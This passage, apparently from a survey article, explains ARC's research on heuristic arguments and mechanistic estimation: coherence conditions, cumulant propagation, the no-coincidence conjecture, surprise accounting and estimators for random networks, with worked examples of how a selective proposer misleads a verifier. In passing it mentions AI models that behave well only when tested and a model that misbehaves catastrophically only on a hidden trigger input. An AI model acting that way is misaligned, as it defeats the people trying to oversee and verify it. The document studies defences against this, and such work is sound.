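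The test only works if the original argument is right. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, the presumption of independence gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, and predicts about three solutions with numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which had a probability of about 5% under the heuristic argument. Mathematicians later discovered that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, which lowers the probability from 1 to 0. An estimator that had locked in the first answer would have been robust to this later argument, but wrong.

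A designer could also cheat by building the expected answers into the estimator, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a large private set of test problems. They had many possible problems to draw on. After sampling the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they could not check how often someone can argue just as convincingly for a false conclusion.

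### Six coherence conditions

Christiano and colleagues also list six properties that any reasonable estimator should have:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constant expectations | The estimate of a fixed number is that number |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
| Respect for proofs | A proof that X is at least 0 has a formal version that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever else anyone adds |
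| Independence of irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged |
| Invariance to repetition and rearrangement | Repeating arguments or changing their order makes no difference |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates |

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it shows a relation.

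An estimator that doesn't need these properties can easily resist adversaries. Christiano and colleagues describe one that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are too complicated for anyone to prove more than that. The estimator then gives 1/2 for AB, and no argument can change this, though a sensible estimate would be 1/4. It also gives 1/2 for each of A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four products always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

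The six properties do not make an estimator robust either, because they force the estimate of 109.5 after the nine high digits. Invariance to rearrangement stops a proposer from gaining by repeating itself, but the proposer can still choose what to include.

Monotonic improvement, the requirement that no argument increases the error, would rule out harm from selection, but it conflicts with the other properties. In the earlier counterexample with three signs, linearity and respect for proofs force the estimate away from the true value, unless the proof that A = 1 also changes the unrelated estimates of B and C.

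### Random models of the primes

The closest thing to a formal estimator in number theory is a random model. Harald Cramér's model treats each whole number x above 2 as prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. The model works for many questions but needs corrections, such as one that raises the twin prime estimate by about 30%.

Christiano and colleagues note that an estimator could reach any conclusion if it allowed corrections by letting an argument prove any property of the primes and then treating the primes as a random set with that property. For example, the unmodified model gives roughly a one in three chance that there is no twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100. A proposer can prove that "either there is no twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, or the primes below 1,000 are exactly these 168 numbers", followed by the correct list. This property is true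 because the list is correct. But a random set almost never matches the list, so nearly every random set with this property has no twin prime pair in the range. The model then gives a probability close to 1 that there is none, although 10,007 and 10,009 are such a pair.

As in Demski's trolling theorem, the proposer has tied the claim it wants to discredit to an unrelated fact that the verifier finds improbable.

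### Letting the argument choose what to track

*Cumulant propagation* is the most developed candidate in the 2022 paper. It estimates the average output of a calculation made of additions and multiplications when the inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution.

The simplest version follows the average of each intermediate value through the calculation and treats all the values as unrelated. If z is an input with mean 0 and variance 1, it estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1. A better version also tracks covariances, which measure how far two values tend to rise and fall together. *Cumulants* extend this to relations among three or more values. Tracking all of them would take too long, so an argument is a list of the ones to track. The estimator computes those and treats the rest as 0. If it receives several arguments, it combines their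 lists.

The proposer therefore cannot submit a false argument. It can only select which arguments to submit, but that is enough to produce impossible answers. Christiano and colleagues consider five variables, each with variance 1, where neighbours have a covariance of 0.9. Following an argument it has been given, the estimator tracks only the covariances between neighbours when it estimates the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅. The five variances contribute 5, and the four neighbouring pairs each contribute −2 × 0.9, so the estimate is 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, although a variance cannot be negative.

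A better guess fills in the missing covariances by assuming *maximum entropy*, meaning the most random distribution that fits what the estimator knows. This gives variables k places apart a covariance of 0.9ᵏ and an estimate of about 1.06. If those covariances are the true ones, different arguments lead the original estimator to very different answers:

| Covariances the argument lists | Estimated variance of the alternating sum |
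|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Neighbours | −2.2 |
| Pairs up to two places apart | 2.66 |
| Pairs up to three places apart | −0.26 |
| All pairs | 1.06 |
| Only pairs that raise the estimate | 11.17 |
| Only pairs that lower it | −5.12 |

Cumulant propagation satisfies five of the six coherence conditions but does not respect proofs, as the negative variances show. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would be a poor fix because it would mean assuming that the untracked terms exactly cancel the tracked ones. A simple version would also violate linearity.

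Maximum entropy removes the impossible answers in this example but does not make the estimator robust. Suppose the proposer lists only the pairs two places apart. Maximum entropy then gives y₁ and y₅ a covariance of 0.66 and treats the odd-numbered variables as unrelated to the even-numbered ones. The estimate is 11.17, a possible variance but more than ten times the true one.

For relations among more variables, maximum entropy can require too much computation, and sometimes no maximum exists. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a variable with variance 1 whose fourth cumulant, a measure of how often extreme values occur, is 100. A bell curve with a tiny chance of one enormous value fits these facts. Making that value rarer and larger always increases the entropy, but the sixth cumulant then grows without limit, so maximum entropy provides no usable guess for the sixth cumulant.

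### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

In the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues tried to narrow the search by adding the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They formalised this principle in three ways.

*Iterated estimation* adapts the martingale property to estimators. If R is part of a larger set of arguments S, then

E(E(Y | S) | R) = E(Y | R).

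For the twenty digits, an estimator that has seen nothing estimates 90, so it should expect its estimate to be 90 after it sees the proof for √101.

*Error orthogonality* requires the error to be uncorrelated with the estimator's other estimates. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets R and R′ contained in S,

E((Y − E(Y | S)) × E(X | R) | R′) = 0.

If the estimator tended to underestimate Y when its estimate of X was high, adding a small multiple of its estimate of X to its estimate of Y would make the estimate of Y more accurate.

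Both properties require the estimator to estimate its own output, which is awkward to analyse. A designer could also satisfy iterated estimation by treating questions about the estimator's own output as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose *accuracy*, which concerns actual errors over a known distribution of problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − estimate) × X is zero, where Y is the true value. With X = 1, this means the errors average zero.

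All three properties concern sets of arguments that do not depend on the answers. Suppose each of the twenty digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. For any particular set of digits that someone picks in advance, the estimator's errors average zero. There are about a million such sets, and the property holds for every one of them. But a proposer who picks the set after seeing the digits can pick a different one each time:

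| How the proposer picks the proofs | Average overestimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| In advance | 0 |
| The first ten digits or the last ten, whichever gives the higher estimate | about 5 |
| Every digit of 5 or more | 25 |

The last row has the same bias as before, an average estimate of 115 for a sum that averages 90. In the middle row, a choice between just two sets causes a smaller bias. An estimator can therefore have completely unpredictable errors for each set of arguments and still make large, predictable errors when someone else chooses the set.

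### Barriers to accuracy

Accuracy is hard to achieve even without an adversary. Christiano and colleagues tested it on two problems, one of which was to estimate the average product of several jointly normal variables. They proved that computing an accurate estimator is *#P-hard* if the estimator must be a weighted sum of a few simple predictors. This makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, and computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists for that. They conjecture that any accurate estimator for this problem is intractable. Approximate accuracy is possible under certain assumptions about the predictors, but they left the general case open.

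The other problem was to estimate the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. Each way of picking one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the picked entries, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. Christiano and colleagues obtained an estimator that is accurate with respect to three particular predictors by using linear regression to find the best weights for combining them. But this does not guarantee that the estimator can withstand a proposer who chooses which products to reveal.

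Such a proposer can mislead an estimator about a three-by-three table with 1s on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. The six products are 1, three of 1/4 and two of −1/8, so the permanent is 1.5. An estimator that adds up the products it has seen would return −0.25 if the proposer showed only the two negative ones, even though tables of this type provably never have a negative permanent. The 2022 paper discusses the same problem in larger tables, where nobody can compute all the products. Christiano and colleagues knew of a better estimator only for the special case where the ways of picking entries that the proposer reveals satisfy an algebraic condition.

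### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The robustness condition might be easier to meet for yes-or-no questions about random objects. Eric Neyman proposed a conjecture of this kind in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, there should be an explanation, even if nobody could prove it.

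Neyman's version concerns *reversible circuits*, which turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits so that one can always recover the input from the output. The outrageous coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. One would then expect about a thousand such inputs, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

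Some circuits do have this property. A circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones, and anyone who looks at it can see why. The conjecture is that a fast verifier exists that reads a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two requirements:

- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

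The second requirement provides robustness to selected advice because it covers every possible piece of advice, including advice from a proposer with unlimited computing power who has studied the circuit and wants to mislead. The verifier doesn't need an opponent or any knowledge of how the proposer chose the advice.

A proposer who can choose the circuit as well as the advice could get around this protection by picking a circuit from the remaining 1%. The verifier must also accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. The heuristic estimate gives it about a 37% chance of having the property. Some such circuits presumably do have it, and the verifier must accept them. If the only advice available is that the first n bits stay the same, the verifier has to accept on that basis, so it will also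 accept similar circuits without the property.

ARC needed several attempts to find a suitable statement. It first considered counting triangles in random graphs, but there the principle was true for an uninteresting reason. It then tried circuits that output a single bit, and asked for an explanation whenever the output is always 1. This version had two problems. A verifier could pass the test without any advice by trying a few random inputs. Many natural types of random circuit also give the same output for every input, so the supposed coincidence was not surprising. ARC solved the first problem by switching to circuits that never output a string of zeros, and apparently solved the second by switching to reversible circuits.

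### How plausible is the conjecture?

If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to *NP = coNP*. Most computer scientists doubt that *NP = coNP*, which would mean that every logical puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Neyman's version is much weaker because it lets the verifier wrongly accept some circuits.

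*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a version with an arbitrarily low error rate. The amount of computation needed to lower the error rate matters because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size. A verifier that could efficiently reach an exponentially small error rate would therefore make no errors, and NP would equal coNP.

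The direct evidence is limited. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the reason for the property was obvious from the circuit. This is encouraging, but larger circuits have more room for hidden structure. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A specific verifier might still work in practice.

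The conjecture remains unproved. According to a note accompanying *A computational no-coincidence principle*, it dates from 2023, and ARC had not worked on it directly for a while, although ARC's wider research partly depends on it.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes replacing the circuits with random neural networks. This requires networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson show that wide, deep random networks meet this requirement exactly when the function each unit applies to its input is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. Tanh qualifies, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, qualifies only if about 0.4 is subtracted from its output. The coincidence in their version is that no input from a given set makes all the outputs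 negative. They do not say whether they expect the conjecture to be true, but they write that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

The principle does not cover coincidences that someone finds by searching through many candidates. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and should each occur 1% of the time. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should occur by chance, and none of those ten needs an explanation. A proposer could search all 1,024 and present only the ten that occur. A verifier should therefore account for how many bits the proposer needed to specify a coincidence. ARC's proposal to penalize arguments for their length is based on the same idea.

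### Progress on random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is a version of cumulant propagation for neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to *multilayer perceptrons* (among the simplest neural networks) with random weights. The algorithm uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running the network on any of them.

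No proposer chooses what to track. The algorithm follows the cumulants up to a fixed order K, and its average squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, their method needs about n times less computation than random sampling for the same accuracy. The proof covers units that apply polynomial functions, but the method also worked in experiments with ReLU:

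| Hidden layers (256 units each) | Best versions of the algorithm compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Around 1,000 times better |
| 4 | Around 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Starts to do worse than sampling at order 4 |

The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. It estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much compute would usually find no examples of such an event.

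The choice of what to track still mattered. Relations that involve the same unit more than once do not shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed the parts of the algorithm that track these relations, the error no longer fell with width, however high they set K. Here the designers could work out in advance which relations were important because they knew the weights were random.

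Wu and colleagues list two cases as open problems: a trained network, whose weights result from a search for good performance, and a network that an adversary has designed. They expect that the estimator will probably need access to the training history or to the adversary's selection process. If so, even a much better estimator would not remove the need to know how the network was selected.

### Criticism and replies

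David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he doubted its plans would work. He put the full programme's chance of success at about 0%, though he thought it might produce useful techniques.

Matolcsi used the Hadamard conjecture to criticize the no-coincidence principle itself. The conjecture says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table with that many rows, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple heuristic argument for it. The principle implies that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. Matolcsi also thought that a formal language for all heuristic arguments would revolutionize mathematics, that the 2022 paper had made little progress towards one, and that ARC had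 put the project aside.

Matolcsi's greatest concern was what he called *empirical regularities*. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data, and no analysis of the model could explain this further. An estimator must accept some such facts without explanation. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as a basic fact, it offers no protection against a model that behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi saw no principled place to draw the line. A search with a limited budget also needs an order in which to explain facts, and he knew of no method for putting the important ones first. This is a form of the selection problem without a hostile proposer, since the search could produce a list of correct explanations that omits the one that matters.

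Another ARC researcher replied that a formal framework for heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would be valuable even if the full plan failed. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that realistic applications could not avoid the question of empirical regularities.

Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to lead ARC, that its position had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a network playing chess against a known opponent, and accepts unexplained facts only about data from outside. It now wants an estimator that can use more or less computation on each question, and no longer plans to divide a limited budget among facts. The estimator should need no argument for a random quantity. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, one explanation of about that length should be enough to answer typical questions,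 although a very specific question that takes n bits to state may need about n more bits of advice.

Requiring a proposer to supply the explanation before anyone asks a question could make selection harder. The proposer could not tailor the explanation to the answer, only the extra advice, which is limited in length. But no estimator of this kind exists yet for trained networks, and nobody has shown that such an estimator would resist advice from an adversary.

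In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that the explanation is not much harder to find than the phenomenon. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%, and thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

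## Does it help to charge for each computation, or to let the verifier choose them?

In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator has to detect cherry-picked arguments. If it doesn't, a separate measure of quality could mark them down. They suggest *surprise accounting* as a possible measure, which penalizes an argument for each computation it presents. A more direct remedy is to let the verifier choose which computations it sees.

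### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post by Jacob Hilton, measures an explanation by adding two kinds of surprise. The first is how often the explanation's own steps worked out for no apparent reason, and the second is how unlikely the phenomenon still is given the explanation. Both are in bits, where an event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ has k bits of surprise.

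Hilton's example is a logical circuit that feeds the same eight inputs into two halves and combines their outputs with a final gate. Its AND, OR and NOT gates look random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin toss landing heads, or 1 bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise per output falls to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

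| Explanation | Cost in bits | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| A check of every input | 256 | 0 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other, so one of them is always TRUE. Checking inputs one by one doesn't help, because each check removes one bit of remaining surprise but adds a one-bit penalty for the computation. The 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues makes the same point about exhaustive proofs, which replace one unexplained fact with another, namely that every step worked out.

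Hilton built the circuit by choosing the first half at random and attaching a negated copy, so it has no further pattern. For some phenomena, such as a network that has memorised unrelated facts, a list may be the best available explanation, and ARC then counts it as good enough.

The 2022 paper has a cruder forerunner of surprise accounting. It scores an argument by the logarithm of the probability that the estimator assigns to the statement after reading the argument, minus the argument's length. This treats every step as equally surprising, which Christiano and colleagues thought unreasonable. Surprise accounting counts only what could have turned out differently, but someone has to decide what the alternatives were. Noticing that a gate is an OR adds 1 bit if the only other option was an AND, and 4 bits if all sixteen possible two-input gates were equally likely.

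### Charging for the high digits

Suppose the proposer wants the verifier to believe that the twenty digits add up to more than 90. A verifier that has seen no digits gives this a probability of about 48%, which is 1 bit of surprise. Proofs of the nine high digits raise the probability to about 98% and remove nearly all of that surprise. But each proven digit could have had any of ten values, so it adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the nine together add 30. The argument therefore increases the total surprise from 1 bit to 30, and anyone searching for arguments with low total surprise would discard it.

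ARC planned a search of this kind. It would start with a general-purpose explanation of a neural network and adjust the explanation's parameters to minimise total surprise while the network trained. A charge works well there because the searcher wants a good explanation. But a hostile proposer can ignore the charge and submit the nine proofs anyway, and the estimator will still return 109.5. Christiano and colleagues expect surprise accounting to help a search for good arguments, but not to stop cherry-picked arguments from fooling the estimator.

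The charge also applies to honest work. Proving all twenty digits incurs a charge of 66 bits, while a sum of exactly 78 had only about 6 bits of surprise before the charge. The sum needs no explanation, but the verifier can't learn it without incurring the charge for the digits.

A verifier could instead discount an argument according to how many others the proposer could have chosen. If the estimator is well calibrated for any one argument picked in advance, letting the proposer choose among 2ᵐ arguments can make the truth look up to about 2ᵐ times less likely than it should. Given the nine high digits, the probability that the sum is 78 or less is about 1 in 3,000. Since the proposer had about a million sets of digits to choose from, a verifier that applied the full discount would give the proposer's argument no weight.

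Christiano and colleagues include a similar allowance in a conjecture about replies. They suggest that for any true statement and any misleading argument against it, there should be a reply whose length, plus the surprise that remains, exceeds the combined length of the statement and the misleading argument by no more than a constant. They doubt that this allowance fully deals with cherry-picking.

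### When the misleading argument is short

An argument's length is a poor measure of how selective it is when the proposer can describe its selection in a few words. For example, if every even-numbered term in a sum of 10,000 terms is +1 and every odd-numbered term is −1, the true sum is 0. If the verifier has not noticed the pattern, the proposer can move the deductive estimate from 0 to 5,000 with a one-line proof that covers only the even-numbered terms.

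Before seeing the argument, the verifier assigned a probability below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to the false claim that the sum exceeds 4,000. Afterwards, it assigned a probability close to 1. The argument reduced the claim's surprise by more than 1,000 bits, while the penalty for its computations was perhaps a few dozen bits. The discount for choosing among arguments doesn't help either, because it assumes that the estimator was well calibrated to start with. This estimator was poorly calibrated because it treated the signs as coin tosses when they followed a rule.

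The missing half of the pattern is just as short. If the verifier asked for an explanation of all 10,000 signs, the full pattern would do much better than the half pattern, since a few extra bits would remove another 5,000 bits of surprise. So a charge can expose this omission only if the verifier, rather than the proposer, decides what needs explaining. The remark about odd numbers in the twin prime example is just as short and also misleads on its own.

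### Nine digits at random

Suppose the verifier picks nine of the twenty square roots at random and asks for their digits. The proposer still computes the digits, but it no longer decides which ones the verifier sees. If it doesn't return one, the verifier at least knows which one is missing.

The twenty digits average 3.9, so nine chosen at random add up to 35.1 on average. Counting 4.5 for each of the other eleven gives an average deductive estimate of 84.6. Extrapolating from the nine gives an average estimate of 78, which is the true sum.

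The total of the nine digits has a variance of 9 × 11/20 × 9.36 = 46.3, where 9.36 is the variance of the twenty digits and 11/20 is the share the verifier leaves out. Its standard deviation is 6.8. The deductive estimate has the same standard deviation, while extrapolation multiplies it by 20/9.

| Digits the verifier sees | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error (root mean square) |
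|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 | 12 |
| Nine at random, deductive | 84.6 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| Nine at random, extrapolated | 78 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| The nine highest, deductive | 109.5 | 0 | 31.5 |
| The nine highest, extrapolated | 133.3 | 0 | 55.3 |

Extrapolation is right on average, but it usually misses by more than the deductive estimate does, and by more than the original guess of 90, because nine digits are a small sample and 4.5 per digit was already a good guess. A random draw can be unlucky, but the chance that it picks exactly the nine highest digits is 1 in 167,960.

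Random choice helps even more with the sum of 10,000 terms of +1 or −1. If the verifier picks 5,000 terms at random, the deductive estimate will usually be within 100 of half the true sum, whereas a proposer who chose the terms could raise the estimate to 5,000.

The protection depends on the proposer choosing the sum before it learns which positions the verifier will check. Otherwise, it can look for a sum whose digits are high in those positions.

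Refusing to extrapolate leads to large errors on long sums. Suppose a million digits also average 3.9, and the verifier sees a thousand at random. The deductive estimate is too high by about 600,000, because it still counts each unseen digit as 4.5. Extrapolation is typically off by only about 94,000. ARC lets its estimators choose computations at random but not extrapolate from them, so it needs another way to reduce the error.

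### What a random choice misses

Some facts are easy to check but almost impossible to find by chance. If a program misbehaves on one input out of 2¹⁰⁰, a proposer who knows that input can prove the fault with a single run, while a verifier testing random inputs will almost certainly miss it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* mentions a model that behaves catastrophically only when it encounters the factors of RSA-2048, so a tester who cannot factor that number cannot produce the input.

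Sampling also fails for tiny probabilities. Christiano and colleagues note that it takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². An argument about structure can take far less computation. In ARC's example, a catastrophe occurs only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

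A random sample can also reveal a pattern without revealing the reason for it. A few random inputs to Hilton's circuit suggest that it always outputs TRUE, but none of them shows that one half negates the other. Finding that takes a search, and a verifier that leaves the search to a proposer again depends on what the proposer decides to report.

### Committing to a rule in advance

As a compromise, the verifier could let the proposer choose the computations but require it to state its selection rule before doing any of them. If the rule depends only on positions, and the proposer knows nothing about the values, its choice is as harmless as a random draw. ARC treats these two methods as interchangeable in its example of the prime-factor scores, where the estimator may examine either the first m numbers or m random ones. If the rule depends on the values, such as "show every digit of 5 or more",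 the verifier can use it to correct the estimate from 109.5 to 82.

In some cases a committed rule is better than a random draw, because it can put the most important terms first. One example is the earlier infinite series, whose terms are +1 or −1 divided by x^(2/3). If the proposer must reveal the terms in order, the sum of the unseen terms has a standard deviation of about 0.55 after a thousand terms and 0.17 after a million. The verifier could not choose terms uniformly at random, because no random draw can make every whole number equally likely.

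The weakness is that the verifier cannot usually tell whether the proposer has already done the computation in private. If it has, the commitment restricts it only as much as the list of permitted rules does:

| What the proposer may commit to proving | Number of choices | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first nine digits | 1 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Any nine digits in a row | 12 | 78.5 | 102.5 |
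| Any nine digits | 167,960 | 59.5 | 109.5 |

Twelve choices are enough to raise the estimate from 90 to 102.5, almost two thirds of the way to the highest figure in the table. The rule "the nine digits starting at √108" covers seven of the nine high digits and no zeros, even though it sounds neutral. The verifier would do better to choose the starting point itself.

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

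In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around a new goal of matching or beating random sampling without extrapolating. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the underlying idea, the *matching sampling principle*, as a conjecture.

Estimating a program's average output from N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. According to ARC's principle, any family of programs with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks of a given design, has a single mechanistic estimator that can match this accuracy in about the same running time, given a suitable explanation, which exists for each setting of the parameters. The explanation must be no longer than a constant multiple of the length of the parameters.

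ARC noticed a flaw in its first version that let the explanation simply state the answer. In the revised version, the program takes an additional input, called the context, and the estimator must give the program's average output for whatever context it receives. The estimator's errors must be small on average over random contexts. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context, so it has to describe something more general about the program.

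ARC illustrates why this might be possible with a circuit that has 100 inputs. A simple analysis suggests that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, and about 10,000 samples would be enough to reveal the difference. The difference may arise because some gates share inputs, which the explanation can point out. Or it may be that only the first ten inputs matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation then needs to mention only the ten inputs, and the estimator can run through the combinations itself. By the same reasoning, a million digits would not average 3.9 by chance, and an estimator given the reason would not need to extrapolate.

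An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, in which an algorithm tracks the network's training, looks for an explanation, and takes about as long as the training does.

In 2025 ARC reported estimators that compete with sampling on several randomly generated problems. These include estimating the probability that a random direction lies on the correct side of each of several random planes, the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent of a matrix filled at random with +1 and −1.

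The main result of 2026 is the method for wide random networks by Wu and colleagues. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions did better than sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, but often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code for the hardware. The theoretical guarantee holds only on average over random weights as the networks get wider, so it doesn't cover any particular network. ARC has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve these algorithms.

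The problem remains unsolved for trained networks. In 2025 ARC had partial results for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the final set of weights. It did not expect its method for random networks to work there, because the relations the method ignores may matter most.

### Would this standard limit the harm from selection?

The principle guarantees only that some good explanation exists. It does not limit what the estimator returns when a proposer supplies a different one. The robustness condition from 2022, by contrast, covers every set of arguments that contains the good one. ARC also does not require the estimator to check that an explanation is true. In its plan, the developers themselves run the algorithm that produces the explanation.

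ARC's reason is that some true explanations cannot be checked with little computation. A training process might try many settings of the parameters and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An explaining algorithm that tracks the search can report this, but has no short proof of it. For explanations that the estimator can verify, ARC would multiply the estimator's running time by the length of the parameters. Longer parameters have more possible settings, so someone could have searched more of them for an unusually high average, and the extra computation compensates for that. ARC does not expect this to be practical, since parameters a billion bits long would make each estimate take a billion times as much computation.

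A proposer who chooses the question could also do harm, because the accuracy guarantee holds only on average over random contexts. Suppose the typical error is 0.01 standard deviations, which is what 10,000 samples would give. The guarantee would still allow an error of 10 standard deviations in one context out of a million, and a proposer could look for that context.

If a verifier can draw its own samples, a simple defence is to compare the proposer's estimate with a sample average and reject the estimate if the two are too far apart. For a yes-or-no output, the average of 10,000 random samples is usually within 0.01 of the true average, so selection could add little more error than that. The check would roughly double the computation.

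This defence is weakest for rare events, where mechanistic estimates are most useful. If 10,000 random inputs produce no catastrophe, the sample is compatible with any probability from 0 to about 0.0003. In ARC's example with three conditions, a proposer could prove that each has a probability of one in a million and omit a link between them. The verifier would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁸. If the link raises the true probability to one in a trillion, the estimate is a million times too low, and the verifier would need around a trillion samples to detect the error.
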